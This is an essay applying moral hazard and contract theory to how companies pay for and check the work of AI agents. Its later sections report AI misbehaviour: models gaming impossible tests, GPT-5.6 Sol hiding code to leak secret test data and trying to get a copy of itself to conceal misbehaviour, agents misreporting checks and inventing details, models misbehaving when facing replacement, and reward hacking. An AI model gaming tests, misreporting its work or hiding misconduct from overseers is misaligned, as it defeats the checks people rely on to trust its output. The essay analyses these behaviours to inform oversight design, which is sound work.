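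Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that won the comparison and nothing for each one that lost. Long answers earned the provider $0.03 each. This made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice and left the customer with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without inspection, which paid according to length alone.

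Rewarding short answers made sense because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three models, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. A short answer was therefore some evidence that the provider had used the better model, and a short answer that also won the comparison was stronger evidence. Although the customer didn't care about length, it was useful for the reason Holmström gave.

The exact payments matter little now, because all three models are old. The contract also assumes that each model's answers will stay their usual length. A provider that told GPT-4o Mini to be brief could change the signal without using a better model, and the customer would have to calculate new payments. The same could happen whenever a provider updates its models. The experiment supports inspecting selectively more strongly than it supports any particular rule.

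A second experiment used 500 reported software bugs and six OpenAI models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. The customer first ran two tests and could then pay to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the customer run the extra tests only if both of the first two had passed. As tests became more expensive, the customer ran them only if both had failed, and eventually not at all. This is probably because a strong model seldom fails both tests, so running the extra tests only after two failures costs less on average.

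Finding the best two-stage contract can require an impractical amount of computation, but some cases are manageable. If the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the provider to use its most expensive model, the customer can pay for just one combination of results, as with the bonus for a passed test with a complete log. The water company could also use two stages without negotiating a special price. For example, it could automatically compare every new bill with the old system's version and ask the clerk to examine only the unusual ones.

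### Logs as evidence of how an AI agent worked

A human contractor's timesheet might record six hours of testing, but the client usually can't tell what the contractor did in that time. An AI agent can log every file it opens, every command it runs and every result it receives, at almost no extra cost. If the agent claims that the billing module matched all 200 old bills, the client can check the log to see whether the agent ran all 200 comparisons or changed the expected answers after six failed.

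Searching a log for such events takes much less work than reading all of it, but the record has to be trustworthy. If the AI agent runs on the water company's computers, the company can record its actions itself. If it runs on the provider's computers, the company may see only what the provider chooses to show. Saig and colleagues note that customers can see their bills but not always the tokens they are billed for. A customer who can't see the tokens is in much the same position as one who receives a timesheet.

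Logs may also contain the AI agent's written reasoning, which looks like an explanation of its actions. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Those models are no longer current, but the finding is a good reason to treat written reasoning as weaker evidence than recorded actions. If the agent writes that it checked the pensioner discount, the company should look for the command that ran the check and its result.

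## What happens when only part of the work is measured

A principal can see from a log that an AI agent ran 200 comparisons, or from a timesheet that a programmer worked for six hours, but not how carefully either handled the unusual cases. Most jobs have some part that the principal cannot observe, and a worker who earns more for the observed part has reason to put less effort into the rest, a problem called multitask distortion.

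*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard model of what happens when only part of the work is measured. It sets out to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could easily count what their workers produce. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover. Teachers can also cheat to raise scores. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

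### Paying for entries when nobody sees the checks

Suppose the water company hires a contractor to type old paper accounts into the new billing program. She also checks her entries against the paper, which catches wrong tariffs and missing discounts. The company can count her entries but can't tell which ones she checked.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker on a flat wage enters 40 accounts a day and compares all 40. Both tasks use the same attention, so a piece rate that makes her enter more accounts also makes her compare fewer. For each dollar of piece rate paid on top of her wage, she enters five more accounts and compares four fewer a day. Each entry is worth $3 to the company.

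The table shows how much the company and the contractor together gain or lose per day, compared with a flat wage. The piece rate doesn't affect the total, because it only moves money from one to the other, but her extra effort does. The effort of the first extra entry is almost no loss to her, and the effort of the last is a loss about equal to the piece rate, since otherwise she would make another. The effort of ten extra entries at a piece rate of $2 is therefore a loss to her of about $10.

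| Piece rate | Entries | Comparisons | Gain if a comparison is worth $1 | Gain if it is worth $3 | Gain if it is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | 40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | 45 | 36 | $8.50 | $0.50 | –$7.50 |
| $2 | 50 | 32 | $12.00 | –$4.00 | –$20.00 |
| $3 | 55 | 28 | $10.50 | –$13.50 | –$37.50 |

If typing were the whole job, the best piece rate would be $3, the full value of an entry. But each extra entry also costs 0.8 of a comparison, so

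best piece rate = value of an entry – 0.8 × value of a comparison.

The formula gives $2.20 if a comparison is worth $1 and $0.60 if it is worth $3. At $5 it gives minus $1, which would mean charging her for every entry. She could avoid the charge by leaving some entries uncounted, so in practice the company should pay a flat wage.

Holmström and Milgrom's general formula has the same form when the count is exact. If luck also affects the count, the best piece rate is lower, because the contractor wants to be compensated for the risk. The best rate is higher if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a contractor who has just read a paper account closely to type it may find it easier to compare, in which case paying for entries would also produce more comparisons.

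### Why a flat wage can be best

In a more extreme version of the model, an hour of comparing is exactly as tiring as an hour of typing. Even a piece rate of one cent then moves all of the contractor's attention to typing, because typing pays more and is no more tiring. With a flat wage, she has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as the company asks. If the work is worthless without any comparisons, a flat wage is better for the company than any piece rate, even if the company can count entries perfectly and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

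Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why few home renovation contracts reward finishing on time, even though builders often finish late and delays can badly disrupt a household. Such a reward might make the builder hurry at the expense of care and good advice, which the homeowner cannot measure. Contracts for commercial buildings do reward finishing on time, and there the work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. The explanation is plausible, though Holmström and Milgrom mention another one. Homeowners often change their plans during construction, and each change could make the deadline unenforceable.

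The result depends on workers doing some good work without extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and need an incentive only to go beyond it. In the example, the contractor makes 40 comparisons a day for a flat wage. If she did nothing without a reward, a flat wage would get the company nothing, and it would have to pay for entries and accept that nobody had compared them. In earlier models, economists usually assumed that people do no work without an incentive, because with a single task the assumption didn't change the best contract.

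An employer can also split the job instead of changing the pay. The water company could pay one person a piece rate to type and another a flat wage to compare. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest.

The model also bears on the dispute between Barzel and Williamson over why firms do work in-house. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Specialised training, which Williamson's theory would emphasise, was not a significant predictor, so the evidence favours Barzel, at least for sales work.

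### Windshields and shoes

In 1994 and 1995 the American company Safelite gradually moved its windshield installers from hourly wages to piece rates. It paid them about $20 for each piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed 19 months of records on 3,707 installers. Many had worked under both systems, so he could compare the same person before and after the switch.

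A given installer fitted about 20% more glass under the piece rate and earned about 10% more. Output per worker across the company rose by 36%, partly because the most productive installers became less likely to leave than the others. In the published version, Lazear (2000), the total increase is 44%. Much of the gap may come from the scale used, because the 1996 figure is a difference in logarithms, and a log difference of 0.36 is an increase of about 43%.

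Safelite only appears to contradict the multitask model. An installer in a hurry could fit the glass badly, but a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company could identify who had installed it. That installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take another paid job. Safelite also used a system in which a randomly chosen worker from the same shop made the repair without pay. Workers in the shop knew who had caused the problem and pressed that person to improve or resign.

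Safelite could therefore measure quality inexpensively by waiting for customers to complain. Its experience is strong evidence that piece rates raise output, but it doesn't show what happens to quality that nobody measures. Lazear thought the case for piece rates was unusually strong at Safelite and might be weaker for managers and professionals.

An American shoe company, which Freeman and Kleiner (2005) call "Big Foot" in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, made the opposite change. Between 1991 and 1994 it replaced piece rates with hourly wages at its two factories. By 1991 its piece-rate workers were earning around $20 an hour, roughly twice what it later paid new employees. Productivity fell by about 6% after the switch, but they estimate that in 1996 the company had over $8.5 million more left after its main costs than it would have had under piece rates.

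The piece rate had encouraged waste that didn't show up in the count of shoes. Workers kept piles of leather beside them so they never had to wait, spoiled more of it, and injured themselves more often in the rush. The company employed extra inspectors to protect quality. It also struggled to introduce new styles, because every change in the work meant setting new rates and often arguing over them. After the switch, it doubled the number of new styles it introduced each year.

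However, besides changing its pay system, Big Foot reorganised production, replaced some of its managers and paid new employees less, so the $8.5 million measures the combined effect of all these changes. The factories also had to sell more shoes as seconds, which Freeman and Kleiner attribute to workers learning new production lines. The case supports the multitask model's predictions about materials, injuries and flexibility, but not about the quality of the shoes.

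### Experiments that inspect quality in secret

In an experiment published in 2018, Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka offered some workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. They also hired inspectors to measure quality accurately without the workers' knowledge, because quality would no longer be the unmeasured part of the job if the workers knew. Workers traded quality for quantity, as the model predicts, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose basic pay was a flat rate. Workers who already earned a piece rate had less room to shift more effort to quantity.

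A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues hired temporary workers in the United States for two days to pack fundraising letters. Each letter needed the right address label and enclosures, and the worker also had to look up the address in a long list and record it. One group of 35 earned $9 an hour, and another of 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or about $10.60 an hour in total. None of them knew that they were in an experiment or that research assistants would later check every envelope.

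| | Flat wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Serious errors per 100 envelopes, such as the wrong address | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Other packing errors per 100 envelopes | 47 | 35 |
| Recording errors per 100 envelopes | 49 | 20 |

The piece rate didn't make people faster, but it seems to have made them more careful. The difference in recording errors is the most convincing evidence of this. Serious errors were rare and varied greatly between workers, and the difference in other packing errors could easily be due to chance.

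Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers on a piece rate reasoned that an employer who counts envelopes probably also checks them, so they should be careful. They tested this in a laboratory with students playing managers and workers, where only some managers could detect poor quality. Quality was lower under the piece rate when a computer chose the pay scheme at random, so that workers could infer nothing about the manager from it, but higher when managers chose the scheme themselves.

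Gratitude for the higher pay is a less likely explanation. Workers in a separate experiment unexpectedly received $18 an hour for the same envelope work, and the quality of their work did not clearly improve.

The two sets of findings are compatible if workers' behaviour depends mainly on what they believe about inspection. Temporary staff on a two-day job have to guess what their employer checks, while someone who has worked in a factory for years has probably learned which faults go unnoticed. The model should therefore predict behaviour best in long working relationships, where the worker knows the measure well.

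Even when quality falls, the loss may be small. *Inefficient Incentive Provision in Multitask Jobs*, a field experiment in large restaurants, found that a scheme that in effect pays workers to lower quality can leave workers, the firm and customers no worse off. An employer therefore needs to know both whether workers neglect part of the work and how much that part is worth. In the typing example, the company should still pay a piece rate if a comparison is worth only $1.

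### AI agents that pass the test and miss the purpose

A programming test measures only part of what the buyer wants from a program. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In the billing program, the instructions might say that pensioners get $10 off while a test expects $12. A program that follows the instructions fails the test, so a model that passes must have taken a shortcut. In one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of the impossible tasks. Newer models have shown similar behaviour.

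In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

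METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. On one task, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

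The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Based partly on other test results, it does not believe the model was far ahead of its competitors. A buyer who looked only at which tests the model passed would have greatly overestimated it.

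When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The tests therefore failed to measure some of the work that would take a person longest to redo. Buyers have the most reason to rely on tests for long tasks, because inspecting the work by hand is expensive.

These results do not show how often AI agents cheat in ordinary work. METR thinks the wording of the task and the instructions can affect the rate, and a test environment may have loopholes that a company's billing system doesn't. METR also counts only the cheating it detects, so the true rate may be higher. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

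### Pay during the job and rewards before it

The contractor who types accounts and the AI agent that exploits a test both do well on the measure while neglecting the purpose of the work, but the measure affects them at different times. The contractor responds to the pay she expects for today's work, so if the company announces on Monday that it will also pay for comparisons, she can make more of them on Tuesday. An AI agent isn't paid, and its behavior comes largely from training that ended before the company bought access to it.

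In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores the results. Training then makes the behavior that scored well more likely. If the score comes from tests, an attempt that exploits the tests can score as high as an honest one.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly such a habit can spread. Suppose that on a set of difficult tasks, honest attempts pass 30% of the time, exploits pass 90% of the time, and exploits start as 1% of attempts. If each round of training weights each kind of attempt by its pass rate, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts triples every round. After five rounds, exploits make up 71% of attempts. Real training is less regular, but this result doesn't depend on the model wanting anything.

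In this example, training makes exploits rarer only if reviewers catch more than two thirds of them and score them as failures. If reviewers catch exactly two thirds, exploits pass only 30% of the time and lose their advantage. If they catch half, exploits still become more common, but more slowly.

Holmström and Milgrom did not consider AI training, and their idea fits it imperfectly. Their worker has limited attention, so more typing means less comparing. An AI agent doesn't tire in the same way, and training could improve honest programming and test exploitation together. METR also does not trace GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating to particular training rewards, although such rewards are a plausible cause.

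A company's contract can still affect its AI agent through the provider. If the company pays for each customer question the agent resolves, and counts silence as a resolution, the provider has a reason to train the agent on that measure. Training might then favour answers that make people give up. Customers would see the effect in the next version of the agent rather than during the current job.

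### What can take the place of a flat wage

Holmström and Milgrom's main remedy is a flat wage, which works because it removes the worker's reason to favour the measured task. A company using an AI agent has no equivalent remedy, because the agent behaves the same way whether the company pays the provider per task or through a flat subscription.

The nearest equivalent to a flat wage is in training, where the provider can give less weight to narrow tests. A flat wage relied on workers doing some good work without a reward, and this would rely on the model doing the same. The model may do so, because language models first learn from large amounts of human-written text and code, much of it competent. But if rewards from tests also make the model better at programming, giving them less weight loses some of that improvement. As with the typing contractor, how strong the reward should be depends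 on how much the unmeasured part of the work is worth.

The company can also measure more of the work, for instance by having a programmer rate how easy the code will be to change. This leaves fewer parts of the job to neglect, but each added measure takes time or money, and an AI agent may find a shortcut to scoring well on the new measure too.

Checks that the agent can't see are often cheaper. The company has 200 past moves with known bills, and it could give the AI agent 150 of them and keep the other 50 where the agent can't read them. An agent that only memorizes the 150 bills will get nearly all of the other 50 wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to learn about secret tests show why such tests should be on a separate system, and the agent's submissions should not be able to send information from that system back to the agent.

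Fifty random held-back cases are good at exposing a program that only imitates the right answers, but they can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one move in 20, the cases will reveal it 92% of the time, but if it affects one in 200, they will do so only 22% of the time.

If the company shows the AI agent its held-back cases after a failure, it can no longer rely on them as a test. A human contractor who receives six failed bills will usually look for the faulty rule, because he expects the company to test other bills. An AI agent might do the same, or it might add an exception to the program for each of the six bills. The company can describe the fault without showing the cases, or replace the cases before the next test.

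Changing the instructions is even easier. METR thinks wording can affect cheating, so a company should probably tell the agent that it wants a correct program, that the tests are only a sample, and that the agent should report any test it believes is wrong. The effect may differ between models, so the company should measure it rather than assume the agent will comply.

Only the provider can change the agent's training, and better checks there carry a risk. Training that penalises the exploits it detects can leave behind the ones it misses. METR raises a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. If they misbehave much less, the problem may have shrunk, or they may have learned to hide it. OpenAI had shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR also saw it reason about the test environment.

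The envelope packers became more careful when they suspected that someone was checking. That suspicion may be enough to maintain the quality of a permanent employee's work, but an AI agent that can distinguish tests from ordinary work may behave well only during tests. METR therefore welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions there. A provider can likewise never use some of its other checks in training, so that they can still reveal cheating that the training checks missed.

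## Whether moral hazard explains the errors of AI agents

An AI agent that works properly only while someone is testing it looks a lot like a contractor who slows down when the client leaves. Economists explain the contractor's behaviour by moral hazard, and they usually recommend paying for results and inspecting the work more closely. If moral hazard also explains AI agents' errors, the same remedies should help. But if a water company's agent produces wrong bills because its instructions were ambiguous, the company could spend a lot on incentives and still get the same wrong bills.

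### The conditions for moral hazard

The standard model of moral hazard has four assumptions. The worker and the principal want different things. Good work requires effort, time or money from the worker. The principal can't see whether the worker made the effort. The worker responds to rewards.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a goldmine. The chance of a rich find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he doesn't. Suppose hard work costs him the equivalent of $10. A flat wage gives him no reason to work hard, but a bonus of just over $30 for a rich find does, because hard work then raises his expected bonus by just over $10.

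The bonus makes sense only if all four assumptions hold. If the miner cared about the gold as much as the owner does, or if hard work cost him nothing, a flat wage would be enough. If the owner could watch him, she could pay him $10 directly for working hard. And if he didn't care about money, the bonus wouldn't affect how hard he worked.

A poor find can also have causes unrelated to effort. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, distinguish a worker's hidden type (what it can do) from its hidden action (what it chooses to do on the job). The client sees only the result, which depends on both and on luck. If the miner is bad at finding gold, a larger bonus won't help. If he knew this when he took the job and the owner didn't, the problem is adverse selection, and she should have tested him before hiring him. If she told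 him to dig where he found silver, he may have worked hard on the wrong thing because of a specification gap.

### Four failures at the water company

The water company's work with an AI agent might go wrong in any of these ways:

- The agent writes a program that bills the standing charge twice when a tenant moves in on the first of the month.
- The company asks for "$10 off for pensioners", meaning $10 per household, and the agent takes $20 off for a couple who both draw pensions.
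- The agent reports that it compared the new bills with all 200 old ones, but it compared only 120.
- The provider runs the agent on a cheaper model than the one the company is paying for.

The table applies the four conditions to the party at fault, which is the AI agent in the first three rows and the provider in the last.

| Failure | Do its interests differ? | Does good work cost it anything? | Did it make a hidden choice? | Would a reward change its behaviour? |
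|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing charge billed twice | No sign of it | No | No | No |
| $20 off instead of $10 | No sign of it | No | No | No |
| Check reported but not finished | Unclear | Not in money | Yes, unless there is a log | Not during the job |
| Cheaper model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The double charge looks like a plain mistake, and moral hazard can cause mistakes. A programmer who saves time by not rereading her code will make more of them, even though she intends none. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to rereading is more computation, and the customer often decides how much to allow. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the effort setting in Anthropic's programming agent governs how many files the agent reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back. If the company chose low effort to save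 money, it knowingly made that saving itself.

The unfinished check is the hardest case to classify. A contractor who billed for 200 comparisons but made only 120 would be a textbook example of moral hazard because he would keep the full fee and save hours of work, but an AI agent does not benefit from the saved time.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, read records of five Claude Code sessions in which the agent had made up details such as a version number and a list of software packages for a user. The agent had produced no reasoning in the turns with invented details, while the turns with extensive reasoning were correct. The user had set the effort to high, and Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. The agent therefore did less work than the user had asked for and presented a guess as a fact, which looks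 like shirking from the outside. But any saving in computation went to Anthropic or the user, depending on how the user paid, rather than to the agent. Five sessions are also weak evidence, and Anthropic was still investigating.

Only the case of the cheaper model meets all four conditions, and there the provider is at fault. The provider's interests can also influence how the AI agent does its work. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as providers or advertisers, whose aims an AI agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. The billing agent might, for instance, recommend a payment service in which its provider has a stake. That would also be moral hazard, but the provider would be the party that gains from it and that a contract could deter.

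### Contracts and rewards with gaps in them

The $20 discount has a closer parallel in the theory of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with the reward function that tells an AI system in training which outcomes count as good. Rewards and contracts have gaps for much the same reasons. Reward designers can't foresee every situation, and some of what they want is hard to turn into a reward, just as it would be hard to prove in court.

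OpenAI, for example, once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score well by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person whose contract paid only for boxes would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract, and she can work out roughly how they would fill this one.

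A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" can't replace that knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, the vase hardly matters, unless it is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult the norms of the people they work for.

The vase example predates today's language models, which have learned from a vast amount of text how people treat other people's belongings. A current AI agent would probably avoid the vase. It is less likely to know that this water company gives one discount per household, because that rule may be unwritten and known only to three people in the accounts department.

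Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that once training begins with a reward that differs from what people want, the designer and the AI agent are pursuing different things, and each may gain at the other's expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic". This happens even though the designer chooses the agent's goal, which would seem to leave the agent with no interests of its own that need an incentive. The difference in goals satisfies the first condition for moral hazard without any dislike of effort. It doesn't need secrecy either, since the boat went round in circles in plain view.

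Economists have a remedy for gaps in a contract, called "selling the firm to the agent." A contractor who pays a fixed sum for a project and keeps everything it earns has a reason to look after whatever the contract would have left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, which is to reward a system for broader results as well as for its narrow task. A system that labels photographs for a social network could also be rewarded for the network's growth and penalized for bad publicity. The provider of a billing agent could train it on later refunds and complaints as well as on matching bills. But these results arrive slowly and have many other causes, so they would be much harder to learn from than a failed test.

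### The case for treating AI agents as self-interested

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating an AI agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus the cost of carrying out the task. They acknowledge that this assumption rests partly on conflating AI agents with their providers, but say that agents may adopt their providers' trade-off between revenue and cost, by design or through training. They also cite evidence that language models can understand and respond to economic incentives. They call the assumption "future-proof" because they expect it to describe AI agents better as the agents improve.

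For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the agent or the provider does the maximising. If the water company is negotiating a price, the provider receives the money and pays for the computation, so the moral hazard model should predict how the provider will behave. The model is less useful for explaining why an agent stopped after 120 comparisons, unless training or the product's settings have given the agent the provider's preference for saving on computation.

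Rauba and colleagues defend the comparison on other grounds. They argue that an AI agent may have seen information that its supervisor hasn't, that its internal workings are hard to interpret, that it may not reveal its reasoning, and that its goals can conflict with its principal's. In experiments they cite, models misbehaved when they learned that someone planned to replace them, and avoided misbehaviour only when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict between goals. This is evidence that an AI agent's interests can differ from its principal's even when no wage is involved. But those situations were staged, and an agent that adds a discount to a billing program usually faces no such threat or conflict.

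Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main evidence from practice is Claude Code's decline in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default effort from high to medium in early March because the program sometimes thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster and made users' limits last longer. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and let users switch back. After complaints, it restored the higher default on 7 April.

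A change the provider announces is not a hidden action, though some users miss the announcement. One user replied to bcherny that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the work collapsed, and that he lost perhaps a day as a result.

Anthropic found two other causes. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it was doing its current work. Then, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The instruction was meant to make Claude less wordy, but it also made it worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

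To a user, all three would have looked like an agent that had stopped trying, but only the lower default resembles the behaviour in Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's model. The bug was a mistake that a provider trying to save money would hardly have chosen, since Anthropic believes it also made the program process more text and use up customers' limits faster. The 25-word rule was a specification gap, because Anthropic wanted shorter messages and also got worse code.

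Anthropic has an interest in people believing this account, and outsiders can't verify all of it. The account also leaves out adaptive thinking, which Cherny had earlier named as one of the two relevant changes. But the episode shows that users can infer little about the cause of a decline in quality from the decline alone.

### When a contractor chooses the model

The theory of moral hazard fits best where a business decides how much computation to buy. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a contractor who uses a language model to answer a client's questions. The client sees how many answers are correct, but not which model or how many tokens the contractor used. The contractor receives a fixed share of the value of the correct answers and pays for the computation.

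More tokens improve the answers, but by less and less. A reasoning model also uses up some tokens before it produces any correct answers. After that,

accuracy = ceiling × (1 – e^(–k × further tokens)),

where k describes how quickly the model approaches its ceiling, the best accuracy it can reach. Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to several small models. On a set of mathematics problems, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 had a ceiling of 50% and a larger version had one of 82%. They assumed that the larger one cost four times as much per token.

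The table uses their fitted values for 100 questions, with each correct answer assumed to be worth $1 to the client. In every case, the contractor buys the number of tokens that earns it the most.

| Contractor's share | Profit with the smaller model | Profit with the larger model | Correct answers the client gets | Value the client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $3.49 | –$0.51 | 43 | $37 |
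| 30% | $10.77 | $9.39 | 47 | $33 |
| 40% | $15.50 | $16.37 | 71 | $43 |

A client who raises the contractor's share of the value from 14% to 30% wastes money, because the contractor buys a few more tokens but keeps using the smaller model. At about 37%, the larger model becomes more profitable for the contractor, and the number of correct answers jumps enough to leave the client better off despite the larger share.

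Paying the contractor more has limits. Even if the client gave away the whole value, the larger model would still get at least 18 questions in 100 wrong because it lacks the ability to answer them. For another pair of models, Sreenivas and Larson calculate that no share would persuade the contractor to switch from the cheaper model, which had a ceiling of 50%, to the better one, which had a ceiling of 75%. The better model used so many tokens before it became useful that the extra correct answers weren't worth their cost. Moral hazard wasn't the problem there, since a client who owned both models would also have chosen the cheaper one.

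Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with a simple learning algorithm as the contractor. The algorithm tried different models and token budgets, was scored on the resulting profit, and gradually settled on the most profitable choices. For the two Llama models, it learned to switch at a share of 41% instead of the predicted 37%. This supports the theory for contractors that maximise profit, which reasonably describes many providers. The result doesn't show that a language model would economise without being told to, because the researchers gave the algorithm profit as its goal.

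### Malenfant's experiment

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closer to the question by experimenting on language models themselves. In its text game, an AI agent that checks for danger gives something up, mainly for another agent's benefit. Each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by paying for a query. A partner that makes the query can then post a warning, but it also gives up the chance to answer a question of its own for a reward. The team succeeds only if every agent chooses its best safe option.

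In the main test of incentives, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the team would succeed if the model made the query and fail if it didn't. The model's own question was worth 0.35 points. Team success was worth one point in total, and Malenfant varied how much of that point went to the model. A model that cares only about its own points should therefore make the query if

its share of team success > 0.35 + cost of the query.

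If the query costs 0.10, the switching point is 0.45. A model with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by helping, although the team as a whole would gain 0.55. Holmström's theory of moral hazard in teams describes this problem, in which a member does too little because the others receive most of the benefit.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point was within 0.013 of the prediction on average. It never made the query when doing so would lose 0.05 points, and always made it when doing so would gain 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was within 0.024 of the prediction on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 was within 0.030.

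Claude Fable 5, by contrast, made the query in 97.9% of the cases in which doing so lost it points, so it had no switching point to measure. It correctly identified which action scored more points every time Malenfant tested this, so it had not miscalculated. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

Opus 4.8 also fits the theory less well than its average suggests. It helped at a loss in 46.3% of cases overall, but in only 14.8% of those where the loss was 0.05, just below the switching point. It must therefore have helped more often when the loss was larger, which is the opposite of what a selfish worker would do.

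The main objection to reading this as moral hazard is that Malenfant assigned the payoffs and spelled them out to the models. A model that then chooses the larger payoff may just be doing what the task seems to ask. When a pupil correctly works out that the lazy miner in a word problem will do less work, we learn that he can do the sum, but not whether he is lazy himself. GPT-5.6 Sol's close fit similarly shows that it can respond very precisely to a stated goal, but not that checking is any burden to it when nobody mentions one.

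To test whether an AI agent has a built-in tendency to save effort, the water company could leave out the points and ask it to compare 20, 200 or 2,000 old bills, without mentioning cost. The company could then use the log to check whether the agent reported more comparisons than it made. If false reports became more common as the job got longer, that would be some evidence of such a tendency, but the company would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the agent losing count in long sessions.

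Malenfant's results also depend on how the game is set up. In a version without a scripted partner, Fable 5 made the query in 55.6% of cases when the query was free, in 5.6% when it cost 0.15, and never when it cost 0.40. We'd expect the two versions to produce more similar results if the model had a fixed level of helpfulness or selfishness. So a company can't safely infer from one experiment how an agent will behave in the company's own billing system.

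If some AI agents follow stated payoffs this closely, a company can accidentally create a problem like moral hazard. Suppose the company's standing instructions are that every tool call costs money and that the agent should keep costs low. The agent may then skip a 2-cent check that would have prevented a $1,000 mistake, because the company told it only about the cost of the check. The company can correct this without paying anyone, by stating what a mistake would cost or by exempting the check from the instruction to keep costs low.

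### Other diagnoses and their remedies

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI agents shirk as people do. Most people dislike work, but designers can in principle give AI agents goals that leave no reason to shirk. If they succeeded, firms would no longer need to monitor agents for shirking. But Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, and they think there is too little evidence to treat AI agents as if they were people. Some studies find that language models behave as if they had consistent preferences, while others find that these preferences are unstable and hard to steer.

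An error that isn't due to moral hazard may be noise. An AI agent's output varies from one attempt to the next, and some attempts go wrong at random. Repeating the work or using a more capable model can remedy this. If an agent calculates an unusual bill correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three attempts will be right about 90% of the time, so the company can use the bill on which most attempts agree.

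Repeating the task won't correct the $20 discount, since the agent will probably misread the instruction every time. An error that recurs in the same place suggests a faulty specification. The company can test this by rewriting the instruction as "$10 off per household, however many pensioners live there". If the error disappears, the instruction was the cause, and the company has fixed it for less than a bonus to the provider would have cost.

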